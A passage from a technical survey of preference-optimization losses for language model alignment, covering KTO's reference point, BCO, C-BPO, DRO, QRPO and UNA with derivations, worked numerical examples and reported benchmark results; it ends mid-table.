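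*PIPA* (2025) proves that KTO with β = 1 and a separate z0 for each prompt is equivalent to a classifier that predicts whether a response came from the policy, which stands for desirable responses, or from the reference model, which stands for undesirable ones. The classifier's prior odds that a response is undesirable are e^z0 to 1, which is even when z0 is 0 and about 20 to 1 when z0 is 3. These odds are a hidden assumption in KTO, and they grow as the policy drifts from the reference model, whatever the actual share of undesirable labels. Using one z0 for the whole batch applies the same odds to every prompt, including prompts on which nearly all responses are good.

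Richemond and colleagues show that, for their own squared-error loss, a constant baseline still recovers the optimal policy if the prompt baseline is the same for all prompts. This condition is more plausible for a narrow task than for a general chatbot.

### How later work changes the reference point

Some extensions of KTO change the labels. *Step-KTO* (2025) adds binary feedback on each step of a mathematical solution, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends KTO to code. Both keep the original reference point, z0, for the final outcome. Other work changes how the reference point is estimated or what it represents.

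Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, replaced the mismatched pairs with the average log ratio of the labelled responses in the batch. Their models generate text by filling in masked tokens over many rounds, so even the probability of a single response has to be estimated, and estimating z0 the original way would take a great deal of computation. In three training settings, models trained with the new baseline had win rates of 65% to 66% against their starting version, compared with 55% to 61% for models trained without a baseline. This result supports having a reference point more strongly than the original ablation does. Part of the gain may be specific to these models, because the researchers prove that the batch average is the single number that minimises noise from the estimated probabilities, and ordinary language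 models compute those probabilities exactly.

The change also brings back the responses that Ethayarajh and colleagues avoided as unrepresentative. In a balanced batch, the high implicit rewards of good responses and the low ones of bad responses roughly offset each other. In a batch of mostly thumbs-down examples, the average would be close to the reward of a typical bad response, so those examples would keep receiving nearly the maximum push.

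*Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) averages implicit rewards over the desirable responses alone. As training continues, these rewards can grow just because the policy has moved away from the reference model. The average grows with them, so a desirable response counts as a gain only if its reward has risen more than those of desirable responses typically have. However, the method needs pairwise data, so it loses KTO's main practical advantage.

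A third set of examples can also define the neutral reference point. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, score possible routes for a car and apply two cutoffs. They treat routes scoring above −0.6 as desirable and those below −1.0 as undesirable, and estimate the reference point from the safe but mediocre routes in between. This uses the middling examples that a single cutoff would force into one class or the other, and gives "neutral" a concrete meaning, but it requires choosing a second cutoff.

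In machine unlearning, where the aim is to make a model forget particular text, a fixed reply can serve the same purpose. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) uses a version of KTO as a comparison method and measures the divergence on the reply "I don't know". The text to be forgotten is the undesirable class, and there is no desirable class. This version also uses the concave log σ curve, so the gradient stays large on text to which the model still gives high probability. This suits unlearning, because the examples are hard when the model has learned them well, not because they are mislabelled.

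Hugging Face's software offers a loss that drops the KL estimate. The documentation recommends it when the desirable responses are better than the model's usual output.

*Humanline*, which shares two authors with the KTO paper, replaces the reference model every k steps with the policy from the previous step. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh argue that people judge a model by a higher standard as it improves, so the model it is compared with should improve too. They also bring back the weighting function that KTO left out. To imitate how people misjudge probabilities, they limit the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for each token to between about 0.22 and 4.48.

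They tested both changes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained to follow instructions. Without the changes, training on fresh responses from the policy gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on a fixed dataset. With them, KTO, DPO and a reinforcement learning method closed that gap using only the fixed dataset. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, but the limits on token ratios were needed to close the gap completely. The method still depended on good data, and results were significantly worse with responses that were very unlikely under the original model. In a separate test on mathematics, updating the reference model at every step made training collapse, while updating it every 12 to 24 steps worked.

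The psychological explanation is again hard to separate from a mechanical one. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh assume that people distort the probabilities of text in the same way as those of monetary outcomes, which they say is unproven. Replacing the reference model also resets the implicit rewards to nearly zero, which returns every example to the steep part of KTO's curve. Examples that had stopped affecting training, including any mislabelled ones, then affect it again, and the loss no longer keeps the policy close to the model training started from.

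## BCO and other losses that train a good-or-bad classifier

Binary labels also suit a technique much older than KTO: training a classifier to predict from a prompt and response whether the label is a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) use the language model itself as the classifier. They prove that the loss of their method, BCO, is always higher than DPO's on the same data.

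### The implicit reward as a logit

A binary classifier computes a number called the logit and converts it to a probability with the logistic function σ. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2 gives about 0.88. In BCO the logit is the implicit reward, h(x,y), so the classifier predicts a thumbs-up for any response that the policy makes more likely than the reference model does. The classifier has no parameters of its own, so training can improve its predictions only by changing how likely the policy is to write each response.

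The standard loss for such a classifier is binary cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability it gives to the correct label:

−log σ(h(x,y)) if y is desirable

−log σ(−h(x,y)) if y is undesirable

As with DPO, the loss starts at log 2, about 0.69. If h rises to 2, the loss falls to 0.13 for a desirable response and rises to 2.13 for an undesirable one.

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a policy can't give every response to a prompt a high logit, because its probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose 90% of users would approve of any answer that the reference model gives to an easy question. The correct logit for each of these answers is log 9, or about 2.2, but their implicit rewards can't all be positive. If the reward is the log odds of a thumbs-up, the correct logit is the ideal policy's implicit reward plus a prompt baseline, β log Z(x), which plain cross-entropy leaves out.

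### Why cross-entropy bounds the DPO loss

The proof takes one preferred response y_w and one rejected response y_l to the same prompt.

1. Let a = h(x,y_w) and b = −h(x,y_l). Since −log σ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), the DPO loss on the pair is log(1 + e^(−(a+b))).
2. The cross-entropy on the two responses is log(1 + e^(−a)) + log(1 + e^(−b)), which equals log[(1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^(−b))].
3. Expanding the product gives 1 + e^(−a) + e^(−b) + e^(−(a+b)).
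4. This is the quantity inside the DPO logarithm plus two extra terms, e^(−a) + e^(−b). Both are positive, so the cross-entropy is always larger.

The DPO loss on a pair is below log 2 (about 0.69) exactly when the policy ranks the pair correctly. The cross-entropy on the pair is never less than the DPO loss, so a cross-entropy below log 2 guarantees a correct ranking, and as the cross-entropy approaches zero, so does the DPO loss.

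Despite the bound, an update can improve one loss and worsen the other. Suppose the implicit rewards are −1 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one. The cross-entropy is 1.36 and the DPO loss is 0.13. If an update moves the rewards to 0.1 and −0.1, the cross-entropy falls to 1.29 while the DPO loss rises to 0.60. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that minimising an upper bound is not always the same as minimising the original loss.

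The proof also assumes pairs, which logs of user feedback don't contain. The algebra still works if y_w and y_l answer different prompts, but the cross-entropy then bounds a DPO-style loss in which the two prompt baselines fail to cancel. (An early version of BCO reweights examples when the two classes come from different mixes of prompts.)

### The reward shift

DPO uses only the difference between two implicit rewards, so subtracting the same number δ from both leaves its loss unchanged. The cross-entropy does change, and BCO exploits this to bring it closer to the DPO loss. The BCO loss is the sum of two averages:

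average of −log σ(h(x,y) − δ) over desirable examples

average of −log σ(δ − h(x,y)) over undesirable examples

For a pair with rewards h_w and h_l, the extra terms in the bound become e^(−(h_w − δ)) and e^(h_l − δ). Their product is e^(h_l − h_w) for any δ. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the best δ satisfies h_w − δ = δ − h_l, which makes it the midpoint, (h_w + h_l)/2. The table applies this to the pair with rewards of −1 and −3.

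| δ | Loss on preferred response | Loss on rejected response | Cross-entropy | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.31 | 0.05 | 1.36 | 0.13 |
| −1 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| −2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| −3 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.13 |

When the data has no pairs, BCO sets δ to the midpoint between the average implicit rewards of the desirable and undesirable classes. Averages over a small batch are noisy, so Jung and colleagues keep an exponential moving average, which blends each batch's midpoint into a running value. Suppose δ is −0.50 and the classes in the next batch average 0.4 and −1.6. The batch's midpoint is −0.6, so if each new batch has a weight of 10%, δ moves to −0.51.

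The midpoint of the averages only approximates the best single δ for a dataset. The δ that minimises the extra terms is half the log of the ratio of the average of e^h over undesirable examples to the average of e^(−h) over desirable ones. The two values agree when all the rewards within each class are the same. A few badly misclassified responses would move the exact value a long way, so the midpoint is probably steadier.

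Tightening the bound on DPO is also a different goal from reaching the ideal policy. If the reward is the log odds of a thumbs-up, the correct shift, δ = −β log Z(x), varies by prompt. BCO uses one δ for all prompts, so Richemond and colleagues' objection to KTO's shared reference point also applies to BCO.

### What the shift changes in training

The shift matters because implicit rewards often drift below zero. The average implicit reward over the reference model's own responses is −β KL(π_ref || π), which is never positive and falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. If the reference model has had supervised fine-tuning on the dataset, the dataset's responses resemble its own, so their average reward should fall too. *From r to Q* (2024) reports that when DPO followed supervised fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses fell, while the gap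 between them grew. Without supervised fine-tuning first, the average reward showed little trend.

With δ fixed at zero, this drift makes the updates uneven. For the pair at −1 and −3, the gradient factor is 0.73 on the preferred response and 0.05 on the rejected one, so training mostly raises the preferred response back towards its original probability. With δ at −2, both factors are 0.27, so training raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the rejected one's with equal weight.

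KTO can't follow the drift because it replaces negative estimates of z0 with zero. When Jung and colleagues used KTO to train Llama-3.1-8B on Capybara, a dataset of conversations, z0 fell to zero early on. From then on, KTO differed from unshifted cross-entropy only in the shape of its loss function.

To measure the effect of the shift, they trained models with and without it under the same settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, cross-entropy beat the fine-tuned starting model in every case even without the shift, and adding the shift raised win rates noticeably. The shift also reduced the extra terms in the bound. With it, the policy moved about as far from the reference model as it did under DPO, whereas it stayed much closer under unshifted cross-entropy and KTO. Average response length in tokens followed the same pattern.

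| Model and dataset | DPO | BCO | Cross-entropy without shift | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback | 326 | 333 | 283 | 298 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Capybara | 387 | 417 | 324 | 323 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, UltraFeedback | 325 | 337 | 310 | 317 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Capybara | 375 | 398 | 331 | 345 |

The shift made responses 9% to 29% longer. Jung and colleagues told the judge to ignore length, but it may still have preferred longer answers, so some of the rise in win rates could come from length. They used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for every method, a tenth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO, which may partly explain why KTO moved so little. Moving as far as DPO isn't always an advantage. *From r to Q* warns that DPO can lower the probability of all the training responses in favour of text outside the dataset, which could cause overfitting.

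### Examples that the classifier gets badly wrong

BCO and KTO differ most on a desirable response with a very low implicit reward, because BCO uses the same log σ curve as DPO. Let u be the distance of the implicit reward from the reference point, which is δ in BCO and βz0 in KTO. With δ held constant, BCO's gradient for a desirable example is

−β σ(−u) ∇log π(y|x)

On desirable examples, with class weights of 1, KTO's gradient is BCO's multiplied by σ(u), the classifier's current probability that the label is a thumbs-up. At u = −4, BCO's gradient is about 56 times as large as KTO's. On undesirable examples, the gap is widest when the implicit reward is very high.

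Jung and colleagues recommend BCO to anyone who wants to treat all examples equitably, but in practice BCO gives more weight to the examples that the policy gets wrong, including any that are mislabelled.

Suppose users press the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever the response. KTO's losses for the two possible labels, 1 − σ(u) and σ(u), always sum to 1, so flipping a random fraction ε of labels changes the average loss from L to ε + (1 − 2ε)L. With ε = 0.1, KTO's gradients shrink by a fifth on average, but the same policy still minimizes the loss. Cross-entropy instead stops raising σ(u) at 0.9 for a response that deserves a thumbs-up, because the upward gradients from 90 correct labels, each weighted by 0.1, then balance the downward gradients from 10 wrong labels, each weighted by 0.9.

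That balance is useful when conflicting labels reflect real disagreement, but it is a flaw when the wrong labels are accidents. If 10% of users truly dislike a response, cross-entropy is minimized at a logit of 2.2, and if 40% dislike it, at 0.4. KTO pushes both logits towards the same extreme, which suits labels that vary because people make mistakes. Feedback logs usually contain both kinds of variation, and a single label on a response isn't enough to tell them apart.

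### Good judges that write badly

Noise doesn't explain every difference between the two curves. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 33,000 maths problems with eight sampled solutions each, and labelled each solution by checking its answer against the known one. It tested unshifted cross-entropy, KTO, DPO and NCA, a loss for several responses to one prompt from *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024).

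Yuan and colleagues used the implicit reward to judge solutions, scoring each step and rating the whole solution by its worst step. They used these ratings to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions written by each of three models. Without any selection, the three models averaged 39.1% correct. Yuan and colleagues also had each model they had trained solve problems from the same test.

| Training | Accuracy when picking solutions (%) | Accuracy when writing solutions (%) |
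|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 45.2 |
| DPO | 50.4 | 25.8 |
| NCA | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| KTO | 45.7 | 46.6 |

The model trained with KTO was the worst at judging solutions but the only one that got better at writing them. Training with cross-entropy produced a model that was useful for judging even with only one solution per problem, where DPO has no pairs to train on, but it reduced the model's accuracy at writing solutions by more than a third.

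A likely reason is that a model judging solutions only has to rank the ones it is given, while the output of a model writing them depends on the probability of every possible solution. The three losses that damaged writing all use the log σ curve, which gives misclassified examples a large gradient. When such a loss lowers the probability of wrong solutions, some of that probability can go to unlabelled text. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and settings chosen for writing might have done less damage. Still, the result shows that a low classification loss is weak evidence of a good policy. It also agrees with the KTO ablation, where switching to a log σ curve (which amounts to cross-entropy with KTO's reference point) removed most of the gain in maths.

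### Learning one user's style from other users' text

Cross-entropy also assumes that the undesirable class is undesirable. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, adapt BCO to a task where this assumption fails. They train a model to write like a particular user, treating that user's past texts as desirable and other people's texts as undesirable. But most headlines by other people, for example, are good, and a loss that lowers their probability can also suppress grammar, relevance and conventions that the user shares.

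Their method, C-BPO, borrows from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains classifiers on known positives and a mixed, unlabelled set. Let s be the share of other users' texts that could pass for the target user's. The average loss from treating the mixed set as undesirable is then s times the loss on user-like texts plus (1 − s) times the loss on truly different ones. Solving for the second loss gives

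[average loss on others' texts − s × average loss on the user's texts] / (1 − s)

where both averages treat the texts as undesirable. C-BPO uses this in place of BCO's loss on the undesirable class, and replaces it with zero if it turns negative, to prevent overfitting. To estimate s, Ma and colleagues train a small classifier to tell the user's texts from other people's, then divide its average score on other people's texts by its average score on held-out texts by the user.

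The subtraction mainly changes how long the user's own texts keep influencing training. At the first update, it only multiplies the upward and downward pushes by the same factor, 1/(1 − s). Later, as the implicit rewards of the user's texts rise, the push on those texts fades less in C-BPO than in BCO. At s = 0.5, the combined loss on one of these texts is −(h − δ), so the push doesn't fade at all while the corrected loss is positive. C-BPO then treats the user's texts much as supervised fine-tuning would, while still pushing down other people's.

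C-BPO also keeps a separate moving average of the implicit reward for each class and sets δ to the midpoint of the two averages. Ma and colleagues found that a single average over a mixed batch drifts towards the average reward of the class with more examples.

Each user had a small add-on module for Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained on equal numbers of texts from that user and from randomly chosen other people. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how much the output's words overlap with what the user actually wrote.

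| Training | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the user's texts | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| DPO with generated negatives | 0.392 | 0.335 | 0.281 | 0.205 | 0.519 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

BCO beat KTO on every task, but both did worse than a method that ignored other people's texts. C-BPO scored highest on all five tasks, though DPO was slightly ahead for Reddit posts on ROUGE-L, which measures longer matching sequences (0.120 to 0.118). Word overlap is a rough measure of style, and the experiments didn't test which version users preferred.

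Two further tests support the idea that shared preferences cause the problem. When Ma and colleagues drew the undesirable texts from people who wrote most like the target user, KTO and BCO performed markedly worse, and C-BPO worked best with a larger s. In a group of similar users, BCO also made the other members' texts much less likely, and C-BPO reduced this effect. C-BPO is still sensitive to the value of s, and it needs other people's raw writing, which privacy rules may forbid.

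## Losses that fit the score of a single response

To use KTO or BCO on scores, a developer first has to sort the responses into two classes, which discards the difference between a 4 and a 5 in the same class. A regression loss uses the score directly to set how far each response's probability should move.

### A squared error in place of classes

For the ideal policy, the reward minus the prompt baseline equals the implicit reward:

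R(x,y) − β log Z(x) = β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

For a policy still in training the two sides differ, and squaring the difference gives a loss:

½ (R(x,y) − V(x) − h(x,y))²

Here h(x,y) is the policy's implicit reward, V(x) is an estimate of the prompt baseline, and R − V is a target for h. If the target is positive, training raises the response's probability until h reaches the target, and lowers it if h overshoots. KTO and BCO have no such stopping point for a response with a single label.

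Squared error also averages conflicting judgements. If 90% of users approve of a response and each vote counts as 1 or 0, the loss over many votes is lowest when h equals 0.9 − V(x). The policy therefore learns from the approval rate, whereas KTO's optimum depends only on which side has the majority. But the gradient grows in proportion to the mismatch, without limit, so if a rater types 1 instead of 5, the whole four-point error goes into the update.

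### DRO learns the baseline with a second network

Richemond and colleagues named their method Direct Reward Optimisation, or DRO. It trains the policy and a value function, V(x), on the same loss:

L(π,V) = ½ E_{x, y∼μ} [(R(x,y) − V(x) − β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)])²]

The symbol μ stands for the model, or mixture of models, that generated the logged responses. The loss provably has only one minimum, at the ideal policy and the true prompt baseline.

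1. The loss is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The ideal policy and V(x) = β log Z(x) make every square zero.
2. Suppose another pair, π′ and V′, also gives a loss of zero. Every square must then be zero, so π′(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / exp(V′(x)/β) for every response that μ can produce.
3. Assume that μ can produce exactly the responses that the reference model can. The probabilities π′(y|x) must sum to 1, which forces exp(V′(x)/β) to equal Z(x).
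4. V′ is therefore the prompt baseline and π′ is the ideal policy.

Training can thus treat the two networks as independent, although the quantities they estimate are linked.

The theorem assumes far more data than a feedback log contains. If each prompt has one response, setting V(x) to that response's score and leaving the policy unchanged also gives zero loss on the log. A value network that memorised its training prompts would reach this solution. DRO works only if the network gives similar values to similar prompts, so that a response can score above or below the usual score for its prompt. Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback, where several responses can share a prompt, which makes this failure less likely than in a log of user votes.

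Let e = R − V − h be the mismatch on one example. Gradient descent makes two updates:

- value function: move along +e ∇V(x)
- policy: move along +β e ∇log π(y|x)

When a response scores higher than the two networks jointly predict, its probability rises and so does the estimated baseline for its prompt. Richemond and colleagues divide the policy update by β, which worked better in practice. The update then splits into two parts:

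(R − V) ∇log π(y|x) − (β/2) ∇(log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)])²

The left part is the usual policy gradient, and the right part pulls the policy back towards the reference model. (The published pseudocode omits β from the right part, which makes no difference at the default of β = 1.) If the responses came from the policy, the right part would have the same gradient as the KL penalty. With logged responses the gradients differ, and the right part acts directly only on text that appears in the log.

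### Why logged responses need a baseline

Reinforcement learning algorithms that sample from their own policy also subtract a baseline, but only to reduce noise. The average of ∇log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses is zero because the probabilities of all responses always sum to 1, so subtracting any baseline V(x) leaves the average update unchanged. When another model wrote the responses, this average is generally not zero, so the baseline affects what the policy learns.

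Suppose the reference model gives responses a and b a probability of 50% each, and the log, written by another model, is 90% a and 10% b. Both responses have a reward of 1, and β = 1, so the prompt baseline is also 1 and the ideal policy is the reference model. With V(x) = 1, every mismatch is zero and the policy doesn't change. With V(x) = 0, both responses have a target of 1, which would require each to become 2.7 times as likely. That is impossible, and because a appears nine times as often as b in the log, the loss is lowest when a has a probability of about 76%. The policy has moved towards the log's mix of responses, even though a is no better than b.

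Richemond and colleagues also bound the damage from a wrong baseline. Let π_V be the policy that minimises the loss when V is fixed, and let V̄(x) be the average of R − h over μ's responses, with h computed for π_V. For every response,

|log [π_V(y|x)/π*(y|x)]| ≤ (2/β) max_y |(V̄(x) − V(x)) (1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x))|

The bound is zero if the baseline fits the policy, or if the policy matches μ, the model that wrote the responses. It is also proportional to 1/β, so the same baseline error allows ten times as much error in log-probability at β = 0.1 as at β = 1. In the example above, the bound is about 2.0 and the largest actual error is 0.71. The bound can be much looser for real text, because the trained policy may be thousands of times as likely as μ to produce a given response, so it shows which factors affect the error but gives little idea of the error's size.

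A single constant for the whole dataset is one such wrong baseline. The best constant is the average of V̄(x) over prompts, and the error on each prompt depends on how far its value is from that average. To measure the effect of this error, Richemond and colleagues trained four versions of DRO on a T5 model with 770 million parameters. The table shows win rates against the starting model, as judged by Google's PaLM 2.

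| | One value per batch | Separate values |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and value in two networks | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| Policy and value in one network | 57.6% | 55.5% |

With two networks, the version with separate values did 4.5 points better than the constant version and won 54.9% of direct comparisons with it. The constant version therefore kept most of the gain over the starting model. Sharing a network between the policy and the value function did much more harm than using a constant. DRO-P, a variant that drops the value network and minimises the variance of R − h across each batch, beat the starting model but did worse than the full method. The full method also beat KTO in side-by-side tests.

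Two networks take more memory, which later work tries to reduce. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) estimates log Z(x) with a small two-layer network that takes the main model's internal representation of the prompt as input. Gradients from the small network don't flow back into the main model, so learning the baseline can't change that representation. The method generates five new responses to each prompt, so the paper doesn't show whether the small network would work with previously logged responses.

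In *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025) argue that training a policy and a value function together is unstable. In their runs, DRO stayed close to the reference model on Flan-T5, the kind of model it was developed on, but drifted steadily away on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for every model, 200 times the rate in the BCO experiments, which may account for some of the drift.

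The replacement for the value network is β log Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) exp(R_j/β), which sums over only the logged responses to the prompt, whereas Z(x) in the prompt baseline sums over every possible response. Substituting this replacement into the loss gives the logged responses target probabilities that add up to 1, leaving no probability for any other response. The method is therefore close to supervised fine-tuning weighted by score. If a prompt has only one logged response, the score cancels and the target probability is 1, however bad the response is.

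In the ablations, removing the estimate lowered win rates against a supervised fine-tuned model by 1 to 5 points, with GPT-4o as the judge. This is weak evidence about whether a correct estimate would help, because the one used is so far from the true baseline. Keeping only a quarter of UltraFeedback's responses, or about one per prompt, lowered win rates by 3 to 4 points, leaving them at 78% to 86%. Scores have no influence when a prompt has only one response, so most of the reported gain probably came from something other than the scores.

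### QRPO chooses a reward whose baseline is known

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) changes the reward so that the baseline has an exact formula and doesn't have to be estimated. The method, QRPO, relies on the fact that Z(x), an average of exp(R/β), depends only on the distribution of rewards among the reference model's responses.

This average is hard to estimate by sampling because a few rare responses with very high rewards dominate it. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate at β = 0.1 would take about e¹⁰⁰ samples per prompt, or more than 10⁴⁰. No estimate would be necessary if the reward distribution were known in advance.

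QRPO gets a known distribution by replacing each score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher:

R_q(x,y) = P_{y′∼π_ref} [R(x,y′) ≤ R(x,y)]

If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A response has a quantile of at most 0.3, for example, exactly when its score is in the lowest 30%, and by definition 30% of responses are. This holds for any prompt and any scoring scale. The partition function is then the average of exp(t/β) over numbers t spread evenly from 0 to 1:

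Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

The prompt no longer appears in the formula. The baseline, β log Z, is about 0.54 at β = 1 and 0.77 at β = 0.1 for every prompt, and the loss is

(R_q(x,y) − β log Z − h(x,y))²

To run the method, a developer samples n responses to each prompt from the reference model and scores them. The training response's quantile is the fraction of these that score no higher than it does. Suppose a response scores 0.8 and four reference responses to the same prompt score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, so its quantile is 0.75. With β = 1, the target is 0.75 − 0.54 = 0.21, and the response should become 1.23 times as likely. If the reference responses instead score 0.7, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, the quantile is 0.25, the target is −0.29, and the response should become about 25% less likely. Scoring all the responses to a prompt harshly or leniently has no effect, as long as the same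 scorer rates them all.

### What quantiles cost and what they discard

QRPO doesn't necessarily need many extra samples. Matrenok and colleagues used one reference response per prompt on Magpie-Air, a dataset of 98,000 prompts with responses from a stronger model. They used three on UltraFeedback and 20 on a set of LeetCode programming problems. But each sample also needs a score, which a reward model or a set of software tests can supply but a log of star ratings can't. QRPO is therefore better suited to automatic scoring than to raw user feedback.

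The estimated quantile is noisy when n, the number of reference responses, is small. For a response at the median, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.5 with one reference response and 0.11 with 20. Minimizing squared error fits the average of the estimates, so some of this noise can cancel out over many similar prompts. In tests where the training responses came from the reference model, performance rose steadily with n. When they came from a stronger model, one or three reference responses worked almost as well as more, because most of the training responses scored higher than nearly everything the reference model wrote.

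Quantiles keep the order of the scores but lose the size of the gaps between them. If the reference responses to one prompt score between 1 and 5, and those to another between 4.01 and 4.05, the quantiles for both prompts span the full range from 0 to 1. QRPO then gives the same weight to a trivial difference as to a large one. It also assigns a quantile of 1 to every response that outscores all the reference samples, whatever the margin, so the signal weakens as the policy improves. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference model between rounds of training.

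The quantile can be passed through a function f, which changes the partition function to ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt. For example, f can turn the even spread of quantiles into a bell curve. But f is the same for every prompt, so it can't restore the gaps between the original scores. With f(t) = log t, the ideal policy matches picking the best of N = 1/β + 1 sampled responses, which is 11 responses at β = 0.1. Matrenok and colleagues prove that for small β, after rescaling β, the ideal policy hardly depends on which f is chosen from a broad class of increasing functions. They argue that QRPO's ideal policy is therefore also close to picking the best of N. In early trials, log t worked slightly worse than the plain quantile.

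The formula fails when many answers have the same score. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and the reference model gets a prompt wrong 90% of the time. A wrong answer then scores at least as high as 90% of the reference model's answers, so its quantile is 0.9. At β = 0.1 this is above the baseline of 0.77, and the loss would make the wrong answer more likely. For scores with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues instead calculate Z(x) from how often each value occurs. In this example the corrected baseline is 0.92, and the wrong answer's probability falls. But the baseline again varies by prompt and has to be estimated, so QRPO loses its main advantage when labels are binary.

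### QRPO's experiments

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, which all need pairs. SimPO adjusts for response length, and REBEL fits the difference between two rewards. They trained 225 models with each method. The chat columns give win rates, corrected for response length, on AlpacaEval 2, a test scored by a language model. The last column gives the average share of software tests that the Llama model's LeetCode solutions passed.

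| Training | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO came first or tied for first in every column, though several of the margins are small. The Magpie-Air results don't show that fine-grained scores help, because with one reference response the quantile can only be 0 or 1. It is in effect a binary label for whether the training response matched or beat one sample from the reference model. On UltraFeedback the quantile had four possible values. LeetCode, with 20 reference solutions per problem, is a better test of graded scores, and there QRPO led DPO by 2.5 points,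 with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4.

In the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, implicit rewards rose with response length under DPO and SimPO but not under QRPO or REBEL. Matrenok and colleagues think this is because turning scores into preferences discards the reward model's correction for length. On UltraFeedback, however, the Llama model trained with QRPO had a win rate of 65.6% before correction for length and 49.8% after, which suggests it had learned to write long answers.

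The best chat results came from very small values of β, down to 0.0003. At β = 0.001, a response with a quantile of 0 has a target log ratio of about −993, so training keeps lowering its probability without getting near the target. Matrenok and colleagues saw models trained with such small values improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply. For general-purpose models, they recommend several rounds with a larger β, updating the reference model after each. With a fixed reward, N rounds at β lead to the same ideal policy as one round at β/N, because each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(R/β). Quantiles change whenever the reference model does, so for QRPO the equivalence is only approximate.

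They didn't compare QRPO with DRO, which had no public implementation, so their tests don't show how QRPO's exact baseline compares with DRO's learned one. QRPO has had one large-scale trial, described in *Apertus* (2025), whose developers used it with scores from a reward model to align open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They divided β by the response length, which gave an average value of about 0.03. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that they switched to DPO for the next version and trained both sizes mainly on newly generated responses.

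### UNA fixes the baseline through the scale

UNA (for "unified alignment") avoids both a value network and extra samples. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *UNA*, convert the feedback and the implicit reward to a common scale and minimise the difference between them. The same framework takes three kinds of feedback:

- For pairs, it applies −log σ to the difference between the two implicit rewards, which is the DPO loss.
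- For binary labels, the targets are 1 and 0. Passing the implicit reward through σ and using cross-entropy gives BCO's loss without the reward shift.
- For scores, it rescales them to between 0 and 1 and uses squared error.

Wang and colleagues leave the normalising function open. If it is σ, the loss for a rescaled score s is

(s − σ(h(x,y)))²

This loss is lowest when h = log [s/(1 − s)], so a score of 0.5 means no change on any prompt. The choice of scale therefore sets the baseline. If 3 is the middle of the scale, a response that scores 3 is treated as neutral, even on a prompt where the reference model usually earns a 5.

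In the derivation, this corresponds to setting Z(x) = 1. Wang and colleagues describe this as a special case that holds when the implicit and explicit rewards are identical. Rescaling the scores doesn't make Z(x) equal 1. With β = 1, if every response to a prompt has a score of 0.8, UNA's target makes each response four times as likely, so the probabilities would sum to 4. The ideal policy would leave the probabilities unchanged, because the responses are equally good. In practice, the policy can still raise the probabilities of the few logged responses by lowering those of other text.

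The next table shows the effect of both losses on a response with a score of 0.8, with β = 1. Under DRO, the effect depends on the value function, so the table includes a prompt with V(x) = 0.6 and an easier one with V(x) = 0.9.

| | DRO, V(x) = 0.6 | DRO, V(x) = 0.9 | UNA, any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
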